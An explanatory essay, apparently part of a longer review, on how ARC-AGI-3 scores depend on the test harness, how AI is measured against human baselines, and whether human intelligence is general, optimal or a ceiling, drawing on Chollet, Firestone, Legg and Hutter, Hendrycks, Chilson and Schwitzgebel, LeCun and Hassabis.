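Later levels count for more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system taking twice as many actions as the baseline keeps 25 per cent of the credit. At ten times the baseline, it would keep 1 per cent. The baseline is the upper-median number of actions among people playing the game for the first time, so it represents a typical beginner rather than an expert.

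*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, but these numbers measure different things. The human figure means that people were able to solve every game, not that each person solved them all, and it ignores wasted moves. The AI score is heavily penalised for wasted moves, so a machine that finished every level with many of them could still score 1 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also acknowledges that ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the size of the initial gap partly reflects how its designers chose the games.

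People still did better than AI. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games during a preview in July 2025, and most of them succeeded. The best AI entry, a small neural network that learned by trial and error, scored 12.58 per cent. The preview used only a few games, so comparing its results with those from March does not show that AI got worse.

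Scores then rose quickly. On ARC Prize's set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.16 per cent in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same kind of set-up and 99.9 per cent on another. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

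Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. A language model retains no information between requests, so the harness must resend anything the model needs from earlier ones. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning, and it condenses the earlier parts of the conversation when it grows too long (compaction).

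OpenAI had pointed out the problem before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high once the company switched on retained reasoning and compaction. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point to the same conclusion.

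TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. So Astra's access to what had already happened in the game mattered more than how long it deliberated over each move. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the whole test. Where both harnesses succeeded, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast. TNW warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, because Sol got that score with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

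Other developers have reported similar jumps. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness. Strands Agents was promoting the product it tested, and it probably used the public games, since ARC Prize does not release the others for general use. Scores on public games are weaker evidence because developers can study the games in advance.

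### Whether ARC-AGI-3 measures learning efficiency

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and ARC Prize treats action efficiency as learning efficiency. By that measure, Astra has matched or passed the typical first-time player. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. It would be unfair to dismiss the result now because a machine achieved it. Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

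The score calls for caution partly because it counts only experience gained during the game, not the trillions of tokens the model saw earlier or any practice on similar games during training. Chollet raised this problem with an earlier version of the benchmark in 2024, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a high score would have to be judged by how the developer achieved it, since a model could train on millions of similar puzzles. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to rule this out. Human players also brought years of relevant experience, and many had presumably played video games. The core-knowledge rule reduces the advantage of prior knowledge on both sides but does not remove it.

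The score also doesn't measure how much thinking goes into the moves. Astra's $19,000 run cost about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, more than most people earn in a day. A person who could examine every possible move at leisure might also need fewer moves. Chollet said of the original ARC benchmark, in a comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that failing it showed a near-total inability to adapt but passing it showed little about how intelligent a system was. ARC-AGI-3 is much more demanding, and success on it is good evidence that Astra can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar worlds in few moves. It is weaker evidence that Astra could learn a trade or a scientific field, where feedback is slow and the environment is not a grid.

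### What exactly is being compared?

Astra was the same model in both tests, so its two scores cannot reflect two levels of intelligence. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it shows under particular conditions. For example, a student with laryngitis may fail an oral examination in a subject she knows well. Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines often forget this distinction, and he calls for "species-fair" comparisons that put both under similar constraints.

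One of Firestone's examples concerns images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that an image-recognition program confidently labels as particular objects. The program makes these mistakes partly because it has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer that a picture is meaningless but looks slightly like a certain object. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people the same restricted choice, people tended to pick the label that the program had picked. The mistakes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the program sees nothing like we do.

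Good performance can also be misleading. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It often did worse on images from hospitals outside its training data. It could also identify very accurately which hospital an image came from, which helped it predict the diagnosis because pneumonia was far more common at some hospitals than at others. A higher score than a doctor's would therefore not have shown a better understanding of lungs.

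With ARC-AGI-3, it is hard to decide whether the harness is part of the system or part of the test conditions. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that thinking can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. *Extended view of the mind* summarises their parity principle, under which something outside the head is part of a person's cognition if it does a job that would clearly count as cognitive inside the head. By this principle, Otto's notebook is part of his memory.

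By the same principle, the adapter's stored reasoning counts as part of Astra's memory, and the 99.9 per cent score belongs to the whole system. Critics of Clark and Chalmers would say that only the model thinks. But it isn't fair to compare a model that has no record of earlier turns with a brain, which has memory built in. Using the same plain harness makes sense for comparing two models, but the score with working memory is more relevant to whether an engineered system can learn a new game in as few moves as a person.

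A harness that contained the rules of the games would spoil the comparison, because the score would then measure what ARC Prize calls "the developer's cleverness". The ability to remember earlier turns, however, is useful in almost any task and reveals nothing about the puzzles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* notes that contest entries for ARC-AGI-3 must run offline on one graphics processor within nine hours. Their scores therefore can't be compared with those of models that run in a company's data centre.

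Human results depend on tools just as much. A mathematician with a library and a computer can solve problems that she couldn't solve in an empty room. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters caught up with the AI because of limits that also removed advantages it would have outside the laboratory. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence is mainly collective, since scientists depend on shared language, methods and institutions. If so, a machine can outperform one scientist without outperforming scientists working together. The article's claim that AI systems work in isolation is less convincing, because they learn from the same shared stock of writing and developers now run agents in groups.

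### Are people already near the limit?

Chollet defines intelligence as a conversion ratio. In a social media post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he argues that such a ratio has a best possible value, so intelligence cannot keep growing, as height could, until some future AI has an IQ of 10,000. He compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly round. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to the best possible value. Chollet grants that machines will be faster and have better memories, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

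He is right that there is a limit, because no learner can extract more information from its data than the data contain. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose that it predicts an endless sequence of zeros and ones whose probabilities follow from a program K bits long. Its total expected squared error, compared with someone who knew those probabilities, is then at most

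(ln 2 / 2) × K

which is about 0.35 K. Even over an infinite sequence, the total never exceeds this amount, so beyond a certain point there is almost nothing left to gain. No real computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, however, and K depends somewhat on the choice of programming language. The theorem shows that learning efficiency is bounded without showing where people stand.

On simple problems, psychologists can work out the best possible answer and measure how close people come to it. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to predict, for example, how long a man would live given his present age, or how much a film would earn given its takings so far. The group's median answers were close to the best predictions possible from real statistics. This supports Chollet, though individuals may have been much less accurate than the median.

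People fall well short of the best possible score on some even simpler problems. If one of two lights comes on at random 70 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to guess that light every time, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess it on about 70 per cent of trials, as if they were looking for a pattern, and are right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Practice and payment reduce this error, but an ideal learner would rarely make it.

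Differences between people are also evidence against the premise. If the average person were near the limit, nobody could learn much faster than average, but some children master algebra in a fraction of the usual time. Prior knowledge explains part of this but probably not all. Astra's results also suggest room for improvement, since they show that the median player used more actions than necessary to win on 96 per cent of levels. They don't prove that Astra learns more efficiently overall, because the best players may have come closer to the minimum and Chollet's formula counts Astra's earlier training against it.

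Kucherov and colleagues discuss some researchers' view that human thinking is nearly optimal in a weaker sense, in that people make close to the best use of limited time, energy and memory. This could be true even if people are far from Solomonoff's ideal. A machine with different limits would have a different optimum, and a contributor to *Why do people think intelligence will be easy?* argues on these grounds that diminishing returns will begin well past the human level. Hector Zenil, who studies how to test AI for superintelligence, sets a standard closer to Solomonoff's. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible, and he says that people do not meet this standard.

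Towell accepts that people learn efficiently but denies that this makes their intelligence nearly optimal in general. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others when averaged over all possible problems. This proves less than he suggests, because most of those problems have no pattern and nobody will ever encounter them. He makes a stronger point about working memory, the handful of items a person can think about at once. You can write 500 variables in a notebook, but you still have to relate them to each other a few at a time, so a notebook doesn't give people everything a machine gains from a larger working memory.

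Towell's main example is AlphaFold, which takes account of interactions across a whole protein at once. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold's skill came from training on about 170,000 known structures, so its success is not evidence of efficient learning. That is correct by his definition of intelligence, but the definition also implies that a machine could far surpass people at predicting protein structures, and at many other things, without being more intelligent than they are.

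There may be no single ratio to maximise. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that anyone can reduce intelligence to one number, and Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified treating it as an amount. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* asks whether general intelligence is one method that works everywhere or a collection of narrow ones, and finds signs in the human brain that it is a collection. For example, damage to one area can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. If learning ability is also a collection, people might be near the limit for some kinds of problem and far from it for others, and an average would hide the difference.

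Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, two minds with the same learning efficiency could still differ greatly in intelligence, defined here as the capacity to achieve complex goals in many environments, because one might take in far more information than the other and forget none of it. External tools would not close that gap. Reading 250 words a minute without sleep, a person would need about 200,000 years to read Qwen3's training text once.

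## Is human cognition a fair standard for measuring other minds?

ARC Prize scores a machine by comparing its moves with those of people new to the game, and METR describes a software task by how long it takes a professional. People are a good standard in two respects. Nothing else is known to do such a wide range of mental work, and anyone deciding whether to give a job to a machine wants to know how well a person would do it. But critics argue that a test built around human abilities mostly measures how much a machine resembles us. A very different mind might be highly intelligent and still score badly.

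### The case for a human standard

Chollet thinks a human standard is necessary, even though he regards human intelligence as specialised. Any intelligence test must consist of particular tasks, and he argues that valuing one range of tasks over another is subjective. The tasks that matter to people are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. If a system excelled only at tasks that had nothing in common with ours, we wouldn't recognise it as intelligent. But Chollet sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't learn more efficiently than we do, or handle a wider range of problems.

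This argument better supports letting people choose the tasks than using human scores to define success. For example, people care about protein structures, but the assessors at CASP judge predictions against laboratory measurements and don't need a human baseline.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its list of human abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. The list has ten abilities, each worth ten points.

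| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Developers have replaced GPT-5 several times since, so its total score is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. It scored zero for storing memories because using a model does not change its connections. Hendrycks and colleagues consider resending earlier material (as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses do) a workaround that hides this weakness.

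The total score also hides GPT-5's inability to store new memories. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, Hendrycks and colleagues take an ordinary average of the ten scores, so strength in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), GPT-5 would score zero overall. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain anything new should count as generally intelligent. Henry Molaison, a patient who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests but could not live independently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a high total could be misleading in such a case, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

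*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, proposes a framework that does not combine scores into a single total. It covers ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The framework assesses what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Evaluators would give each system a wide variety of private tasks for every faculty, and an independent body would audit the results.

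A large sample of adults would take the same tests as the system, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The sample would be demographically representative, except that everyone in it would have at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the evaluators would report the percentage of these people the system outperformed. This would be a clear improvement on many existing baselines, such as the human score for OSWorld, which came from computer science students. But this has not been done yet. Burnell and colleagues present profiles of hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are still lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

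Most people would fail a test of "human-level" intelligence that required scoring above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the true share is higher, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair (and normally distributed scores), only one in eleven would pass.

Percentiles also cannot show how far a system exceeds the human range. A machine slightly better than everyone in the sample would have the same profile as a vastly better one, and both could score 100 per cent on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Such a scale ends at human performance only because researchers designed it that way.

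### What counts as human-level?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the assumption behind much discussion of AGI that minds lie on a single line from narrow AI through the human level to superintelligence. They call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard.

The human baseline shifts because people tend to drop a test once machines pass it, as Korteling and colleagues also complain. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reputedly joked that nobody calls a system AI any more once it works. But there can be good reasons to revise a test. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess without the broader abilities that people bring to the game. If researchers fixed the baseline in advance, as Burnell and colleagues propose, it would be harder to change it without a good reason.

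Human cognition is a vague standard because nobody knows how to weigh different strengths and weaknesses against each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a model that lists every type of mental task, gives each a weight and assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that some other model, about equally plausible, will always give a very different result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
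| Proving theorems | 90 | 30 |
| Writing software | 80 | 50 |
| Persuading strangers | 70 | 60 |
| Day-long office tasks | 30 | 80 |
| Housework | 10 | 90 |
| Average if all five count equally | 56 | 62 |
| Average if housework doesn't count | 67.5 | 55 |
| Average if housework counts for half | 38.75 | 72.5 |

System B is ahead if all the tasks count equally, but System A is ahead if housework doesn't count. Researchers' actual weightings differ this much. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor skill half the weight in its generality score, because of evidence that the body is central to human cognition.

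Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human standard unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, and ask why apes aren't the standard. People learn language easily but are bad at reasoning about abstract propositions, and a test designed by a different species might give more weight to such reasoning.

Korteling and colleagues use Moravec's paradox to make the related objection that how hard people find a task is a poor guide to its complexity. Test designers who confuse the two will give machines too much credit for calculation and too little for vision.

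Some tests designed for humans also suit machines badly. To measure speed, Hendrycks and colleagues ask the test-taker to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. This ability is worth one point out of 100, half as much as knowledge of science. It is hard to see why a mind that never needed a mouse would be less intelligent, though the task may be a reasonable test of whether a machine can use an office computer.

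### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas, subhuman ones in others, and surprising errors even where it is generally excellent. They contrast this with "familiar intelligence", which resembles our own. An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, by acting as we do, or inwardly, by using the same mental processes. Turing's game tests only for outward familiarity.

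Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but an image-recognition program gives it a completely different label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which also cause people to make ridiculous mistakes, but which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence.

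So a single absurd mistake doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent overall. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it is intelligent overall either, for the reason Chollet gave about skill at chess. Strange mistakes still matter, though. A hospital that uses a program to read prescriptions needs to know how often the program confuses two drugs, and staff may find it harder to anticipate a strange mistake than a familiar one.

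The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls systems with this uneven pattern "savants". Her examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are far more general than a chess engine but fail at some tasks that most adults find easy. To be indistinguishable from a normal person, they would have to improve at those tasks and be "dumbed down" where they excel. Developers have little reason to do that. Schneider therefore warns that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with her about the pattern but are wary of the word "savant", because the related medical label has encouraged stereotypes of autistic people.

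For a similar reason, Korteling and colleagues doubt that machines will ever merely match people. They argue that by the time a machine could understand us as a friend does, it would already surpass us in many other ways.

### A measure without humans

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without referring to people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express this as a formula:

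Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be a person, a program or anything else that receives information and chooses actions. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. V(π, μ) is the total reward, from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Σ means adding up the results for every environment whose workings a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

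K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit, since they cannot weight infinitely many environments equally. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but choosing it would seem odd. Because simple environments have more weight, agents that look for simple patterns tend to score well.

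On Legg and Hutter's definition, Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best ones, scores higher because it can learn something in almost any environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does and always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No human comes close to that maximum, but Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. They suggest that we might not do especially well compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

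Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To find K, we would have to rule out every shorter program, some of which might run for a very long time before producing a result. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that their measure is a definition and not a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and offers an approximation for that purpose.

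A further problem is that K depends on the choice of programming language, or more precisely the "reference machine" that runs the program, as in Solomonoff's theorem. Changing the reference machine can add at most a fixed number of bits to K, because a program can translate from one machine to another. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But each bit halves or doubles a weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million.

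Suppose someone designs a language in which the single digit 0 stands for chess and every other program has to begin with 1. Chess then has a one-bit description, which gives it a weight of one half. If Deep Blue wins nearly every game, it gets almost half a point from chess alone. The basic learning program can get at most half a point from all other environments combined, and only if it performs perfectly in every one. Deep Blue therefore ranks higher, although neither program has changed. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded that scores on the measure are subjective for this kind of reason.

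*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses one of Legg and Hutter's suggestions, which is to use the reference machine with the fewest internal states. This would probably exclude the chess language, but we would still need a reason to believe the smallest machine gives the fairest weights. Legg and Hutter's formula leaves people out, but someone still has to decide how much each task matters. Most of us could at least explain why we care more about medicine than noughts and crosses, whereas it is unclear how anyone would argue for one reference machine over another.

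Legg also co-wrote DeepMind's 2026 framework, which compares machines with adults. The two projects are compatible, since a definition of intelligence in general doesn't have to be the best way to find out what a particular machine can do.

### What if a machine does better at everything?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He thinks intelligence consists of many types of thinking, each with its own scale. Google's memory far exceeds ours, but we don't call Google a superhuman AI because we do many things better than it does. Kelly expects engineers to create many kinds of minds that will be "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily superior to us.

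If Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, the human brain cannot be at the top of one, so his argument counts against a ceiling as much as against superintelligence. He also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, but to ask this he has to set aside his objection to a single scale.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post replying to Kelly, argues that intelligence can be compared without a single scale. A centre fielder in baseball needs several skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is still much better at the job than the post's author, because they are much better at all of these skills. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way.

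This answers the objection about weights. If a and b are the two systems' scores on a task and w is its weight, the difference between their totals is

Σ w × (a − b)

When the first system does better on every task, none of these terms can be negative, so it scores higher however we distribute the weights. The weights could change the ranking of Systems A and B only because each system was better at something.

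But someone still has to choose the tasks, and the list has no natural end. A system that outperforms people at every task on the list would no longer do so if a single task were added at which people do better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people cannot detect electrical fields in water, for instance, and that no finite being could achieve every possible goal in every possible environment. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by requiring better performance only in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition therefore depends partly on human interests, but that doesn't make it meaningless.

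A machine also doesn't have to beat people at every task to be more intelligent overall. Suppose it is 50 points ahead of people on 99 tasks and 50 points behind on one. People have the higher total only if that one task gets more than half the weight, which would be hard to defend in a measure of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess engines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". By the same reasoning, they should accept that a machine could one day be more intelligent than people by almost any plausible metric.

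They think this is unlikely, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as their minds are built differently from machines. Kelly agrees. He argues that engineers always have to make trade-offs, so a general system cannot do everything as well as specialised ones. That may be true, but a general system can surpass people without matching every specialised system, and it can use a chess engine when it needs one.

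His comparison with physical machines is more persuasive. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a group can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything. The same is true of mental work in late 2026. The best systems are ahead of people in research-level mathematics but behind them in long office tasks, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight each task is given.

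### When should a machine be like a person?

Human-likeness is a sensible target when human judgement determines what counts as a good result, such as whether a letter of condolence is comforting or a joke is suitable for a wedding. A machine that advises on such things should judge them much as the letter's reader or the wedding guests would. Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to test whether a system's voice sounds natural and whether the system can converse without long delays. Korteling and colleagues think that human-like social intelligence could be useful in health care and entertainment.

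A machine doesn't have to work the way a person does. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaded people largely by writing faster than any person could.

A mathematical proof is correct if every step follows, even if the reasoning seems alien. A predicted protein structure is accurate if it matches the real one, and making AlphaFold think more like a biologist would not in itself improve its predictions. Resembling a human can be a disadvantage in such tasks, as it was for Turing's machine, which had to get a sum wrong to pass for a person. Human baselines are still useful. A hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program needs to know how accurate each is, but it has no reason to want the program to make the same mistakes as the radiologist.

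Mathematicians may also want a proof they can understand, because they hope to use its ideas elsewhere. Korteling and colleagues warn against demanding this of AI in general, since it could limit machines to solutions people can follow. They argue that people should trust AI based on how it performs in tests, just as they trust aeroplanes they don't understand. This is good advice when the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. But testers who expect a machine to fail only where a person would might not think to try the pneumonia network, for example, on X-rays from another hospital.

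## Are human minds universal, or only suited to human problems?

Measuring machines against people makes more sense if the human mind can deal with any kind of problem, not just those our ancestors faced. Two leading AI researchers argued about this in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and that brains are "extremely general".

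The answer affects whether human intelligence is a ceiling. If human thought has blind spots, a mind without them could understand things that no person ever will. If it has none, other minds might think faster or remember more, but people could in principle understand anything those minds could.

### The dispute about blind spots

LeCun's main example is chess. A player has to search a branching tree of possible moves, and people have too little memory and speed to search much of it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, applies this to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history. It is no longer difficult to write a program that plays far better than Carlsen. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

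Goldfeder and colleagues also think that calling human intelligence general is circular, because people who do so define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans have it. They argue that evolution made people very good at learning skills that helped them survive, and much worse at learning others. We don't notice this because we rarely think about problems we can't handle. As LeCun says in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

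Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, lists things that programs can do but unaided people cannot, such as telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke, or working out a password from the sound of typing. He also quotes Chollet on an odd weakness in human planning. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but when psychologists asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest city next.

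Yampolskiy also reproduces a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's fibres and inserted a device that always shuffled the signals in the same way. The brain would receive all the same information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children. The brain's visual areas rely on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

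He is probably right about the child. But in 2007 Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues showed that a computer can recover the layout of shuffled images, because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. Engineers who understood this could, in principle, build a second device to unshuffle the signals. The example therefore shows a limit on what a brain can learn to perceive, but one that people can understand and perhaps get around. The same is true of Yampolskiy's examples, since people wrote the programs. These known weaknesses make it more likely that there are others we haven't noticed, but they don't show that anything is beyond human understanding.

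Hassabis thinks that LeCun has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent agent would do well in every computable environment, as Legg and Hutter's measure requires. A general one only needs a design that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis believes that the brain has such a design. He accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he finds it remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

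Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain could learn anything computable. Even if it could, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They propose that AI research aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. Such an intelligence could learn to beat people at anything people do, as well as learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

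Much of this dispute is about words. Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun is describing what it can do with the resources it has, so both could be right. But the remark about a tiny sliver also implies that the problems people can't handle vastly outnumber the ones they can. That is true if we count every possible problem, and the theorem LeCun relies on shows why most clearly.

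### The No Free Lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all methods of learning from solved examples do equally well on the cases they haven't seen, if we average over every possible pattern of answers and count each pattern equally. He and William Macready published a similar result for search methods in 1997. Both are known as No Free Lunch theorems.

In a simple example, two learners see whether a river is frozen on Monday and Tuesday mornings, then predict whether it will be frozen on Wednesday morning. One expects Wednesday to be the same as Tuesday, and the other expects the opposite. Since the river is either frozen or not each morning, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns over the three days.

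| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Learner who expects the same | Learner who expects the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. No method could do better, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, two patterns remain possible, one with yes on Wednesday and one with no. Any prediction is right in only one of them. The same argument holds for a million inputs instead of three. It also holds for an AI that chooses from a large collection of methods, which Yampolskiy suggests could escape the theorem. Choosing a method based on what the AI has seen is itself a learning method,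 so the theorem still applies.

Real rivers do not freeze and thaw at random. Suppose the river changes at most once in any three days. This rules out yes–no–yes and no–yes–no, leaving six patterns. The learner who expects the third day to match the second is now right in four of the six (67 per cent) and the other learner in only two (33 per cent), so a small regularity in the world can make one method right twice as often as another.

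Chollet makes this point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. The theorem gives all problems equal weight, whereas the laws of physics make some problems far more common than others. Yampolskiy also cites research by Max Tegmark and colleagues, who attribute the success of artificial neural networks partly to physics. For instance, things mostly affect what is near them, and the basic laws involve only a few variables each. A learner that expects this kind of simplicity has an advantage almost everywhere in our universe.

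*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the theorem, and LeCun adds that by any measure of complexity almost everything is random. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has such a description. The rest contain almost no pattern.

LeCun is right that no mind could solve all such problems, but this limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, since neither can predict a sequence that has no pattern. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that people have blind spots that another mind would lack. LeCun doesn't believe in a ceiling, and he tells Manyika he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain.

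Whether human minds are universal depends on how well human assumptions fit the universe beyond the places where people evolved. Physics provides some encouraging evidence. People discovered quantum mechanics, and students learn it every year, even though nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for it and it contradicts nearly everyone's intuitions about objects. We can't tell how representative this success is, because we wouldn't know about any laws of nature that people are unable to discover.

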